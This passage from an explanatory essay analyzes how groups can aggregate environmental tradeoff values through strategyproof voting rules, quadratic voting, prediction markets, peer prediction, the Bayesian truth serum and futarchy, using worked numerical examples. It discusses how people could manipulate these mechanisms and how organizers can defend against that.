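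*Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 proof that no rule can be strategyproof, proportional and free of dominated results, so better phantoms can't remove this conflict. Other researchers have found strategyproof rules that don't use moving phantoms, but none of these rules is proportional.

Cembrano and colleagues also measure how much total satisfaction a group gives up by requiring a proportional rule. They define a voter's satisfaction as the number of points the group assigns in line with that voter's wishes. Their new rule, UtilProp, gives the highest total satisfaction of any proportional moving-phantom rule on every set of ballots. With four attributes, it always achieves at least half of the highest possible total. It never gives less total satisfaction than independent markets, so it is probably the better choice for a group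 that wants proportional weights.

A stronger guarantee would let each voter assign an equal share of the points, but only to attributes that don't yet have more than that voter wants. Cembrano and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule can provide this guarantee while treating all attributes alike.

*Discrete Budget Aggregation*, by Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke, shows that rounding the independent markets result to whole numbers with several standard methods lets voters gain by lying. If voters may submit fractions but the result must be in whole points, the only strategyproof rules that can produce every possible result are dictatorships. If the ballots are also in whole points, stepwise versions of the moving phantoms are strategyproof. The simplest solution is to publish the unrounded result.

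For tradeoff values, the bigger problem is that these rules measure distance by differences in points. Moving an attribute from 1 point to 2 counts as much as moving it from 50 to 51, although the first change doubles its rate against an attribute whose points stay the same and the second raises it by only 2%. The result also depends on the amounts described on the ballot, as with any division of points.

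### Three activities under the logarithmic rule

The logarithmic rule picks the consistent values whose logarithms are closest to those of the votes. It avoids these problems, but Conitzer and colleagues left open whether voters can gain by lying under it. In 2021, Freeman and colleagues noted that nobody had analyzed this.

The budget theorem does suggest an answer for three activities. What follows is an inference from that theorem, not a published result.

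The three tradeoffs around the triangle of forest, gasoline and trash are gallons per acre, bags per gallon and acres per bag. A voter who says 100 gallons per acre and 2 bags per gallon must say 1/200 of an acre per bag, so the three numbers multiply to 1. Their logarithms therefore have the same form as a budget, but add up to zero instead of 100. Adding the same constant to all three logarithms makes them positive, and rescaling makes them add up to 100, without changing which results are closest to a voter's ideal. The logarithmic rule then becomes the welfare-maximizing budget rule, so it should be strategyproof for three activities.

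This holds only if voters judge the result as the theorem assumes, by adding up the logarithmic errors on the three pairs with equal weight. Someone who cares about only one pair can gain by lying about the others. In the earlier example, the three voters' ballots were (100, 2, 200), (300, 1, 300) and (200, 3, 600) in gallons per acre, bags per gallon and bags per acre. Honest votes lead to a tie among results with 1.5 to 2 bags per gallon, and dividing the gap equally gives 1.82. If voter 3 wants a high gasoline tax and doesn't care about forests, this voter can report (100, 3, 300) instead. The tied results then range from 2 to 3 bags per gallon, and the equal division gives 2.29. The lie also moves both forest rates further from voter 3's honest values.

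The tie-break also matters, because dividing the gap equally is fair but not strategyproof, even for voters who weigh all three pairs equally. With honest votes, the result is about (182, 1.82, 330). If voter 1 reports (100, 2.31, 231) instead of their true ideal of (100, 2, 200), the result becomes about (173, 2, 346), which is closer to that ideal on the first two rates and further away on the third. Multiplying the factors by which the three rates miss the ideal gives 3.30 for the honest report and 3.00 for the false one, so voter 1 gains by lying.

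The budget rule breaks ties toward an equal split. Applied directly to tradeoff values, this would favor a result in which an acre, a gallon and a bag are equally bad, so the outcome would depend on the choice of units. But the theorem also holds if the logarithms are measured from any fixed set of consistent values. The organizers can therefore announce a reference set before the vote, such as the values officials already use, and choose the tied result closest to it by squared difference in logarithms. The reference can then decide the result, but a fixed reference is probably still the better choice for a small panel whose members have a stake in the outcome. In a large public vote, one person can seldom gain much from the equal division, and its fairness matters more.

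### Four or more activities

With four activities, the six rates must be consistent around several triangles. A single total no longer captures this requirement, so the budget proof fails. The rule also stops being strategyproof, as the following example shows. The table gives each voter's values in bags of trash, with units chosen to keep the numbers small.

| | Gasoline | Forest | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
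| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Voter 3, honest | 2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Result with honest votes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 3, exaggerating | 8 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Result with exaggeration | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Distances here are measured in doublings and added over all six pairs. When everyone votes honestly, the result puts gasoline at 1 and has a total distance of 20 from the votes. Raising gasoline to 2 would increase the total to 21. If voter 3 instead reports 8 for gasoline, the total is 24 with gasoline at 1 and 23 with gasoline at 2, so the result changes to 2. This reduces the distance between the result and voter 3's true values from 10 to 9. A tie-breaking rule could not prevent this, because there are no ties.

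The lie works because raising gasoline's value affects three pairs. Voter 3 considers the new result better on gasoline against trash and gasoline against forest, but worse on gasoline against water. An honest ballot would support the change on two pairs and oppose it on one. By placing gasoline above water, voter 3 makes the ballot support the change on all three. With three activities, changing one activity's value affects only two pairs. If one pair gets better and the other gets worse by the same amount, the voter gains nothing by exaggerating.

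Results for rankings also change between three and four alternatives. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) assumes that voters prefer a group ranking that disagrees with their own on fewer pairs. With up to three alternatives, the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest total disagreements, is strategyproof with a suitable tie-break. With four alternatives and a number of voters divisible by four, or with five or more alternatives and an even number of voters, no strategyproof rule can both treat voters equally and respect unanimous agreement on a pair. Lederer found the proof by computer and checked it with a program for verifying mathematics. The shortest known version uses about 200 sets of ballots.

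A group has more options with numerical values than with rankings. It can choose one activity as a base and take the median vote on each other activity's rate against it. Each median is strategyproof, so a voter who judges each of these rates separately can't gain by lying. In the four-activity example, with trash as the base, honest votes give (2, 1, 1). Under the logarithmic rule, voter 3 had to lie to get that result. Voters can still gain by lying if they care about a pair that isn't on the ballot. For example, someone who wants water to count for more than gasoline could exaggerate the rates of both against trash.

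*Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) gives another reason to use separate medians. If there are three or more voters and they care about the straight-line distance between the result and their ideal point, separate medians have the best worst-case guarantee of any strategyproof rule that treats voters equally. The total distance is at most about 55 percent above the minimum. Jia also describes older results showing that when voters may weigh the rates differently, a strategyproof rule that respects unanimity has to decide each rate separately. Since voters' weights are rarely known, organizers who expect serious manipulation are safer using a base activity.

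### Charging voters for influence

A median doesn't reflect how much people care. If two voters slightly prefer 4 bags to 5 and a third voter would be badly hurt by 4, the median is still 4. Quadratic voting addresses this by letting people buy extra votes, each at a higher price than the last.

Buying v votes on one question costs v² tokens, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Each extra vote costs more than the last, and the tenth alone costs 19. People keep buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to them, so someone who cares three times as much buys roughly three times as many votes. If every vote cost the same, people would tend to spend all their tokens on the question they care about most.

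Suppose the group is voting on whether to raise the official value from 4 bags to 5. The two opponents spend 9 tokens each and get 3 votes each. The supporter spends 81 tokens and gets 9 votes, so the increase passes, 9 votes to 6. The supporter can still exaggerate, but doing so leaves fewer tokens for other questions. The same formula can also set a number directly. Each voter spends k² tokens to push the value k percent up or down, and the group repeats this until the pushes cancel out.

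Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives tried quadratic voting in 2019 to decide which of 107 bills to prioritize. Each member had 100 tokens, enough for 10 votes on one bill or 5 votes on each of four. An equal pay bill came first with 60 votes. The trial showed that politicians can use the system and get a clear order of priorities from it. The trial did not test whether members voted honestly, and colleagues from one party have less reason to deceive each other than opposing interest groups do.

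If people pay for votes with money, richer people have more influence. If an extra dollar matters a tenth as much to a rich voter as to a poor one, and both feel equally strongly, the rich voter buys ten times as many votes. Giving everyone the same number of tokens prevents this, but tokens measure only how much a person cares about one question compared with the others on the ballot. Someone affected by a single rate can put 10 votes on it, while someone affected just as much by each of four rates can put only 5 on each. Organizers could therefore weaken a group by adding questions that matter to it.

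Collusion is harder to prevent. Suppose one voter cares only about gasoline and another only about forests. Voting alone, each spends 100 tokens and gets 10 votes on their own question. If they agree to each spend 50 tokens on each question, each gets about 7.1 votes per question, or 14.1 together. Both then have 41 percent more votes on the question they care about, which reduces everyone else's influence, and larger groups gain more. A secret ballot helps because neither voter can check whether the other kept the agreement, but friends and political allies may trust each other anyway.

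For most tradeoff values, these problems probably outweigh the benefits of quadratic voting. It is better suited to a small body with known members, such as a council deciding which disputed rates to revise first.

### Voters with several identities

All these rules assume that each person votes once. Under the median rule, a voter who can't gain by exaggerating can still gain by opening fake accounts. If the third voter in the opening example opens two extra accounts in an online vote, the votes become 2, 4, 10, 10 and 10, and the median rises from 4 to 10. In a vote with 1,000 real people, of whom 600 want fewer than 5 bags and 400 want more, someone needs 201 fake accounts to move the median above 5.

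Quadratic voting is even more exposed to fake accounts if people pay with money, because splitting a purchase across accounts makes it cheaper. Ten votes cost $100 from one account but $10 from ten accounts. If every new account comes with free tokens, the attacker doesn't have to pay the $10.

Voting rules can be made immune to fake accounts, but then they barely respond to the voters. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008), Conitzer proved that for a choice between two options, an immune rule that treats both alike can follow the voters only when they are unanimous, and must otherwise toss a coin. For a tradeoff value, a rule is also immune if it keeps the official value unless all voters are on the same side of it. Extra accounts can't help, because one real voter on each side is enough to keep the official value in place. In a large electorate, that value would almost never change.

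Organizers therefore have to make fake accounts difficult to create or easy to detect. Conitzer and colleagues suggest making it laborious to open more than one account. If registration takes ten minutes, 201 accounts take 33.5 hours. That would discourage most individuals, but not a company that expects to lose millions from a gasoline tax. A longer procedure would also keep honest people from voting, especially those with little free time.

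They also suggest examining how accounts are connected in a social network. An attacker can easily link fake accounts to one another but has more trouble getting real people to connect with them, so a large cluster with only a few links to everyone else is suspicious. But it could also be a group of recent immigrants or a small religious community, so organizers should ask such accounts for further proof of identity before excluding them.

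Conitzer and colleagues also mention some monitoring of participants' identities. Monitoring is the most reliable defense if the values will affect taxes or permits. The organizers can send one voting code to each person on the electoral roll and protect privacy by storing the codes separately from the answers. For a website that only advises individuals, a registration test is probably enough, since an attacker has much less to gain.

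## Rewarding knowledge with markets and peer scoring

A median gives informed and uninformed voters the same influence. Suppose 100 voters agree that only the climate effect of gasoline and trash matters. Twenty use EPA's current estimate for a bag of trash, so they answer that a gallon of gasoline is as bad as 0.75 bags. The other 80 still use EPA's estimate for its old, larger bag and answer 0.39. The median is 0.39, although all 100 would have answered 0.75 if they had known the current estimate.

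Conitzer and colleagues think a vote may be enough when the voters are experts who all know every activity equally well, but they expect this to happen rarely. Prediction markets, which they take as a model, attract informed people without anyone checking credentials.

### How a market draws in people who know

Suppose the organizers open a market on whether EPA's estimate for a bag, now 11.8 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, will be below 15 kilograms two years from now. A contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if it is. Someone who has studied EPA's revisions and puts the chance at 80 percent expects to gain 30 cents per contract, so they buy, which raises the price. People who know nothing about the estimate can't expect to gain, so they have good reason to stay out. Traders who are willing to risk more have more influence, and they choose questions where they think the current price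 is wrong.

Ordinary betting markets work badly on obscure questions. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, points out that they can't produce a price unless several people coordinate to bet on the same event. Taking part also seems irrational for most people, because anyone who finds a stranger eager to take the other side should wonder what the stranger knows. Hanson's solution is the market scoring rule, an automated market maker that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula and whose losses are covered by a sponsor.

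In the logarithmic version, let q₁ be the number of "yes" contracts the market maker has sold and q₀ the number of "no" contracts. The sponsor chooses the liquidity parameter b. The cost function and the price of a "yes" contract are:

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₀/b))

p = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₀/b))

A trader pays the amount by which the trade increases C. Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 0.50. Buying 50 "yes" contracts costs 100 ln(e^0.5 + 1) − 100 ln 2, or $28.09, and moves the price to 0.62. The price rises during the purchase, so the average cost is 56 cents per contract. A second trader who thinks the chance is 70 percent then buys until the price is 0.70.

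| | "Yes" contracts | Cost | New price | Profit if yes | Loss if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trader | 50 | $28.09 | 0.62 | $21.91 | $28.09 |
| Second trader | 34.7 | $22.99 | 0.70 | $11.74 | $22.99 |
| Together | 84.7 | $51.08 | 0.70 | $33.65 | $51.08 |

If the event happens, each trader's profit is b ln(new price / old price). For the first trader this is 100 ln(0.62/0.50), or about $22. Traders who want the highest expected profit therefore move the price to their own estimate of the event's probability. Hanson describes the same arrangement as a chain of forecasts, in which anyone may replace the latest forecast by agreeing to pay off the person who made it.

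The sponsor's cost depends only on the first and last prices, no matter how many people trade in between. Starting from 0.50, the sponsor can lose at most b ln 2, here $69.31. A larger b makes the price steadier but raises the sponsor's maximum loss. With b at 1,000, the same 50 contracts would raise the price only to 0.51, and the sponsor could lose $693.

The logarithmic rule also lets specialists bet only on their own subject. Hanson proves that a bet on one event given another does not change the probability of the second event. Someone who knows how much methane a landfill would leak in a wet year can bet on that without changing the market's estimate of how likely a wet year is.

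### How accurate large markets are

In an early comparison that Hanson cites, the Iowa Electronic Markets came closer to the results of US presidential elections than major polls in 451 of 591 cases. Recent studies of Polymarket and Kalshi, two large exchanges, have found more mixed results. They mostly examine calibration. Prices are well calibrated if, for example, contracts priced at 20 cents pay off 20 percent of the time. Betting markets often show a favorite-longshot bias, meaning that contracts on unlikely outcomes are priced too high and those on likely outcomes too low.

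*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, a 2026 comparison of the two exchanges, shows that an average over all subjects can hide large differences in calibration. It also finds that larger trades in Kalshi's political markets went with more compressed prices, meaning prices too close to 50 cents, so a large bet is not always a sign of better information. According to *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026), Akey and colleagues found an especially large bias in weather markets. This is discouraging because a market on a city's highest temperature settles within days on a thermometer reading, which gives traders fast and clear feedback.

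An analyst can correct a known bias in market prices. If contracts priced at 10 cents have paid off only 6 percent of the time on similar questions, the analyst can read 10 cents as a 6 percent chance. But this requires a long record on the same kind of question, which a new market on landfill emissions would not have.

Manipulation is a bigger concern when the price influences policy. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly moved the prices in 817 markets and then recorded them every hour. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more trading or an outside source of probability estimates. An election market usually has all three, while a market on landfill methane might have none.

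With a small subsidy, manipulation is also cheap. If the true chance is 50 percent, the first trader in the table loses an average of $3.09 by moving the price to 0.62. A waste company would readily pay that to influence a tax. Whoever moves the price back can expect to gain the same $3.09, which is too little to justify an expert's time. Raising b to 10,000 would raise both amounts to $309, but the sponsor could then lose up to $6,931.

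### When no event can settle the bet

The market on EPA's estimate can be settled because EPA will publish a number. No such number exists for a tradeoff value, so nobody could say which contracts should pay. Even the EPA market predicts only what the agency will publish, which may differ from what landfills emit.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest rewarding people whose tradeoff values are close to those that later participants propose. The simplest version encourages people to guess what others will say. Suppose a voter considers a gallon as bad as 6 bags, but thinks there is a 70 percent chance the next participant will say 2 and a 30 percent chance they will say 6. If the organizers deduct a dollar for each bag of difference, the voter loses an average of $2.80 by answering 6 but only $1.20 by answering 2.

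A market that settles on its own final price has a similar problem. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, describes such a market as a bubble without fundamental value, since a contract is worth only what later traders will pay. The review also discusses a market on whether scientific experiments would replicate. The market predicted 75 percent of the outcomes correctly, and the researchers settled it on its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The review rightly rejects this as evidence for markets that settle on their own prices, because the traders had expected to be paid based on the real results.

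### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) developed a better way to pay people according to each other's reports. Its example is about product reviews but works equally well for landfill inspections. Suppose a landfill is equally likely to be sound or leaky. An inspector gets a good reading 85 percent of the time at a sound landfill and 45 percent of the time at a leaky one, so 65 percent of all readings are good.

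An inspector with a bad reading should now think the landfill is probably leaky. But a second inspector still has a 54 percent chance of a good reading, because even leaky landfills often give one. If the organizers pay inspectors for matching reports, the first inspector can expect to earn more by falsely reporting a good reading.

Under peer prediction, the organizers use the first report to calculate the chance of each possible second report. They then pay the first inspector the logarithm of the chance they had given to the report that the second inspector actually makes:

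score = ln P(second report | first report)

After a good first report, the organizers expect a second good report with a chance of 71 percent, and after a bad one, 54 percent. For an inspector with a bad reading, the expected scores are:

- Honest report: 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69
- False report: 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75

Honesty is better because a false report makes the organizers too confident that the second reading will be good. The organizers can add a constant so that nobody has to pay, and scale up the scores to make careful work worthwhile. Inspectors don't have to calculate anything if they trust the organizers to do the calculations correctly.

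The proof assumes that the second inspector is honest too. If all inspectors always report good readings, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, while honest inspectors score −0.63 on average. Nobody gains by being the only honest one, so inspectors who settle on "good" have no reason to stop. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing whose reports to compare only after all the reports are in, and hiring an outside expert when the pattern looks suspicious. The first measure makes deals between pairs harder, but it doesn't help if everyone gives the same answer.

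The organizers also have to know the probabilities. A website can estimate them from millions of old reviews, but a group voting on tradeoff values for the first time has no past answers to use. If raters differ in taste, the organizers need to know how each type of rater tends to answer. If a rater has a private hint about what the next person will say, the rater may report that prediction instead of an honest opinion.

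### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which the management professor Drazen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't require organizers to know any probabilities. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer's score is

ln(actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares),

so it is positive for answers that are more common than people predicted. (The full version also rewards accurate predictions.)

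Suppose a survey asks whether a gallon of gasoline is worse than two bags of trash, and 40 percent say yes. People who say yes predict that 45 percent will say yes, while people who say no predict 25 percent. The geometric mean of the predictions for yes is about 32 percent, so "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.32), or about 0.23. "No" scores about −0.10, although it is the majority answer.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. The "yes" voters expect 45 percent of people to vote "yes". If they realize that the average prediction will be lower, they expect "yes" to score well. The "no" voters expect "no" to score well for the same reason. A voter can therefore expect to gain by stating an opinion they know is unpopular, which they couldn't if they were paid for agreeing with others.

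Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognized. A third of the items did not exist, so any claim to recognize one of those was false. Some participants earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to know, which rewarded exaggeration. In the truth serum groups, the top-scoring third of participants won $25 each.

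| Average share of items people claimed to recognize | Real items | Invented items |
|---|---|---|
| No special incentive | 58% | 20% |
| 10 cents per item | 71% | 42% |
| Truth serum | 57% | 14% |
| Truth serum and 10 cents per item | 57% | 14% |

The researchers had told the truth serum groups that honest answers score higher, so this promise may have had an effect regardless of the formula. In a later experiment, 27 people saw what each answer earned without any explanation, and they claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that people do respond to the payments themselves. When both groups earned money for claiming to recognize items, people who had signed an oath claimed 52 percent of the invented ones, compared with 21 percent under the truth serum. But the truth serum couldn't correct sincere mistakes. In one experiment, 54 percent of the truth serum group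 claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", probably because they confused it with "interjection".

One experiment comes close to a vote on values. Participants voted on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that funds art projects, or keep the money. Support for the donation was 44 percent when the vote was binding and 76 percent when it was hypothetical. In a hypothetical vote with truth serum payments, support was 47 percent, or 50 percent among people who had practiced with the payments first.

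This result is promising for surveys that ask what people would pay, which often produce inflated answers. But the four groups had fewer than 30 people each on average, so the true difference between the binding vote and the truth serum could easily be 20 percentage points. Weaver and Prelec also mention an earlier study in which the method reduced the inflation but didn't eliminate it.

The theory assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the population and updates them using only their own opinion. Weaver and Prelec doubt that people have such beliefs, and note that people with the same opinion make quite different predictions in practice. The experiments suggest that the method can work anyway, at least when respondents have no strong reason to influence the result.

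### Markets that settle on a late report

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, combine peer prediction with Hanson's market. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and report a probability.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The final participant's forecast takes the place of the outcome. If it is r, each "yes" contract pays r dollars.
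4. The last k participants receive a flat fee, and the organizers pay everyone else according to how much they moved the forecast toward r.

If the previous forecast was p, the new one is q and the final one is r, the payment is

b [r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

In the earlier trade, the first trader bought 50 contracts for $28.09. If the final forecast is 0.70, the contracts pay $35, for a profit of $6.91. If it is 0.50, they pay $25, for a loss of $3.09.

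Participants might try to mislead the people who come after them, since confident final forecasts pay better. The flat fees reduce this temptation because at least k people report after each participant whose pay depends on the final forecast. If each of those k people adds some independent information, one misleading report has little effect on the final forecast. Nobody knows in advance who will be last, because the market closes at random. With a 1 percent chance of closing after each report and k set at 20, the market gets about 100 participants on average, and each has an 18 percent chance of receiving the flat fee.

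The design also makes empty agreement less attractive than peer prediction does, because if everyone repeats the previous forecast, nobody improves on it and the formula pays everyone zero. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that participants share the same initial beliefs, reason perfectly and don't mind risk. It also assumes that their pieces of information are independent of each other once the truth is known, and that none is too weak. If many participants have read the same newspaper article, the independence condition fails and the final forecast may repeat any mistake in the article.

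Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the mechanism with real participants, and they describe results for similar methods as mixed. It is still reasonable to try for factual questions that won't have an answer for decades, such as how much methane a landfill will leak over a century. For facts that people can observe but nobody officially records, they mention another proposal, in which arbiters report what happened and peer prediction determines their pay.

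### Paying for values

Inspectors who visit the same landfill get related readings because the same leaks cause them, so other inspectors' reports are good evidence of what an honest inspector saw. But two voters can sincerely hold unrelated values, and more information need not make them agree. Paying one voter according to the other's answer then rewards the voter for being typical or for predicting other people well.

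In the earlier landfill example, 100 members of the public counted a gallon as one bag of trash, and 30 people living beside the landfill counted it as a quarter of a bag. If the organizers pay people more for answers closer to later ones, a resident who expects most answers to be one bag has a reason to say one bag too. If all 30 residents do this, the median stays at one bag, but the published votes are unanimous, so nobody learns that the residents object. If the result were the geometric mean instead, it would rise from 0.73 bags to 1.

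The truth serum gives the residents a financial reason to be honest only if they think their view is more common than other people think it is. Suppose everyone knows that 30 of the 130 voters live beside the landfill and how they feel about it. Everyone then predicts the shares correctly, so every answer scores ln 1, or zero, and nobody has a financial reason to lie or to tell the truth. If a loud campaign has convinced people that 40 percent of voters share the residents' view, when the actual share is 23 percent, the residents' honest answer scores ln(0.23/0.40), or −0.55, while the majority's answer scores 0.25. Residents who foresee this would earn more by hiding their opinion.

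According to *Collective Revelation*, applying the truth serum to pure tastes, such as a preference for red or white wine, requires assuming that each person's taste is an independent draw from a distribution that everyone knows. Wine preferences may come close to this, but political values don't, because people in the same family, neighborhood or party tend to share them.

Late-report markets have an even more basic problem with values. The proof behind them assumes a truth that makes the participants' information independent, and pure value judgments may not have one. The last participant's forecast would partly reflect that person's own priorities, and everyone else would earn money by predicting them. Markets also give more influence to people who can afford to risk more money. This is tolerable for a forecast, since wrong bets lose money, but it would be unfair in deciding how much a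 landfill matters.

There is also less need to pay for honest values. When the median is used to set a single tradeoff, voters with single-peaked preferences already have no reason to lie, and peer payments could give them one. The best argument for payment is that it makes people take more care. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, the truth serum groups spent 7 minutes 23 seconds on the survey, compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds for the others. Organizers can encourage care more safely by paying everyone for their time and adding a bonus for correct answers to factual questions about the briefing.

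### Experts who inform and voters who decide

Conitzer and colleagues also suggest strictly separating experts, who teach the voters the key facts, from voters, who set the tradeoff value. In the opening example, the 20 informed voters could explain EPA's new estimate to the other 80, and would need to convince only 31 of them to move the median from 0.39 to 0.75. Letting only the 20 vote would give the same result here because all 100 voters have the same priorities. But if the 20 were landfill engineers who cared unusually little about land use, the group would adopt their priorities along with their knowledge.

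Paying experts for changing votes would reward persuasion, and an expert who exaggerated could earn more than one who was accurate. It would be better to pay them for forecasts that someone can check. For example, an expert who moves the estimated chance of a leak from 50 to 80 percent in a market with b at 100 gains $47 if inspectors find a leak and loses $92 if they don't. Few scientists would risk their own money this way, so the organizers could give each expert a fixed starting balance and let them keep what remains.

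Accurate forecasts don't guarantee a fair briefing. An oil company could pay for correct statements about harm from landfills and never mention gasoline. Organizers should therefore let experts with opposing views choose some of the facts and answer each other, and should require all the experts to disclose who pays them. Voters may also ignore the briefing, since one vote is unlikely to change the result of a large election. A few hundred randomly chosen voters, paid to spend a day on the question, would probably learn more than a million people who received a leaflet.

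A briefing can change people's values as well as correct their factual mistakes, as the longer description of deafness changed its weight in the disability surveys. To measure this, organizers can brief a random half of the voters before they vote and the other half afterward, then let everyone revise their votes. If the two groups differ in their estimates of emissions, the briefing has probably corrected a mistake. If they agree on emissions but differ on how bad a given amount of warming is, someone should check whether the wording swayed them, and the organizers should test another version before publishing a value.

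## Voting on values and betting on consequences

Choosing a policy requires a forecast of its effects as well as a tradeoff value. Suppose a town is considering a policy that would save gasoline but create more trash. Forecasters expect residents to use 900 gallons and create 1,300 bags a day if the town adopts the policy, and 1,000 of each if it doesn't. If the tradeoff value is 2 bags per gallon, the total harm is equivalent to 900 × 2 + 1,300 = 3,100 bags with the policy and 3,000 without it, so the town should reject the policy. The policy saves 100 gallons but adds 300 bags, so it is worth adopting only if the tradeoff value is above 3 bags per gallon.

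*Futarchy*, by Robin Hanson, the economist who devised the market scoring rule, proposes a form of government in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and speculators bet on which policies will raise it. A proposal becomes law when the betting clearly indicates that it would increase expected welfare. In the town's case, the voters choose the 2 bags per gallon and the market supplies the four forecasts. A landfill engineer who thinks 1,300 bags is too high can make money by correcting that forecast, but has only one vote on how to weigh bags against gallons.

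Hanson's case for futarchy rests on three premises: democracies often adopt harmful policies because they ignore people who know better, it isn't very hard to tell afterward whether a nation is doing well, and betting markets are good at gathering what people know. On April 25, 1996, Hanson first posted the idea of markets that advise on specific decisions, according to *My Best Idea* (2026).

The town could run separate markets on gallons and bags and combine the forecasts, or have people bet directly on the total harm. With separate markets, the town can change its tradeoff value without starting new markets, and residents can see whether they disagree with the forecasts or with the value. But separate markets work only if each extra bag does the same harm. Suppose the landfill overflows at 1,500 bags, and the market forecasts an average of 1,300 because there is an even chance of 600 or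 2,000. The average is below the limit even though there is a 50% chance of overflow. In that case, the market should be on the total harm, including the harm from overflow.

### Trades that count only if the town adopts the policy

A conditional market is a prediction market whose organizers cancel all trades unless a specified decision is made. Suppose a contract pays one cent for every bag that residents create on an average day next year. The town opens one market that applies if it adopts the policy and another that applies if it doesn't. The price is $13 in the first market and $10 in the second.

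A trader who expects only 1,200 bags under the policy sells a contract for $13. If the town adopts the policy and the trader is right, the trader pays out $12 on the contract and makes $1. If the town rejects the policy, everyone in that market gets their money back. The trader can therefore ignore what would happen without the policy.

In *Conditional Markets*, Hanson builds the same kind of bet from ordinary contracts. Suppose a 40-cent contract pays $1 if the town adopts the policy, and a 12-cent contract pays $1 if the town adopts it and the landfill overflows. The prices imply that the chance of an overflow given the policy is 12/40, or 30 percent. Someone who thinks this is too low can trade 40-cent contracts for 12-cent ones. If the town rejects the policy, both kinds are worthless, so the trader neither gains nor loses from the exchange.

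Even when trades are refunded, traders' money is tied up in the meantime. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and a trader thinks it is worth 55, but the town has only a 10 percent chance of adopting the policy. The expected profit is half a cent, or 1 percent. A savings account that pays 4 percent a year is a better investment. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter post from the prediction site Manifold, makes the same comparison. Prices for unlikely decisions can therefore stay wrong even when people know they are wrong.

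### Why a price may not measure an effect

The main objection to futarchy is that conditional prices measure the wrong thing. It has four steps:

1. To choose well, the town needs to know what the policy would cause.
2. A trade counts only if the town adopts the policy, so traders consider everything that is likely to be true in that case.
3. Some of those things may affect the outcome without being caused by the policy.
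4. The price can therefore make a policy look better or worse than it is, and the town may choose the wrong option.

In statistical notation, the market estimates P(outcome | decision), while the town needs P(outcome | do(decision)), the probability of the outcome if someone steps in and makes the decision happen.

Suppose the policy saves no gasoline and only adds trash, but the council tends to adopt such policies when it expects high fuel prices. Residents drive less in those years anyway, and use 900 gallons a day instead of 1,000. The markets will correctly forecast 900 gallons if the council adopts the policy and 1,000 if it doesn't. At 4 bags per gallon, the policy then appears to save gasoline worth 400 bags of trash, more than the 300 bags it adds.

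*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by a blogger called Anders_H, gives an example of a US election with seven equally likely states of the world. North Korea attacks in two of them, no matter who wins. Hillary Clinton wins in three states and Jeb Bush in the other four, and each group includes one attack. Market prices therefore imply a risk of 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush, which makes Bush look safer, although the true risk is 2/7 with either. The market's estimates differ because the fate of the North Korean leader is related to both the election and the attack.

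In both examples, someone other than the market makes the decision. Anders_H suggested committing in advance to follow the market, so that nothing else could influence the choice. The blogger Dynomight argued in 2025 that this isn't enough, using an example with two coins that Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. People trade contracts on both coins, and at the end the organizers flip the coin whose contracts have the higher price. Those contracts pay $1 if the coin lands heads, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund.

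A is the better choice for anyone who wants heads and has to choose now. But if traders expect to learn before the market closes whether B always lands heads or always lands tails, a B contract is worth more than 90 cents to them, even though B is slightly less likely than A to land heads. Someone who buys the contract for 90 cents makes 10 cents if B always lands heads. If B always lands tails, its price collapses, the organizers flip A, and the buyer gets the 90 cents back.

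Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this as a real market and promised to reveal B's nature 24 hours before the close. B's price rose to about 90 percent, as Dynomight had predicted. Another user opened additional markets to correct the gap, but the gap remained.

The final decision in Bailey's market was still good. Once traders know what B is, they choose B if it always lands heads and A otherwise. The chance of heads is then 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84 percent, compared with 60 percent for always flipping A. The early prices would have misled only someone who acted on them before B was revealed.

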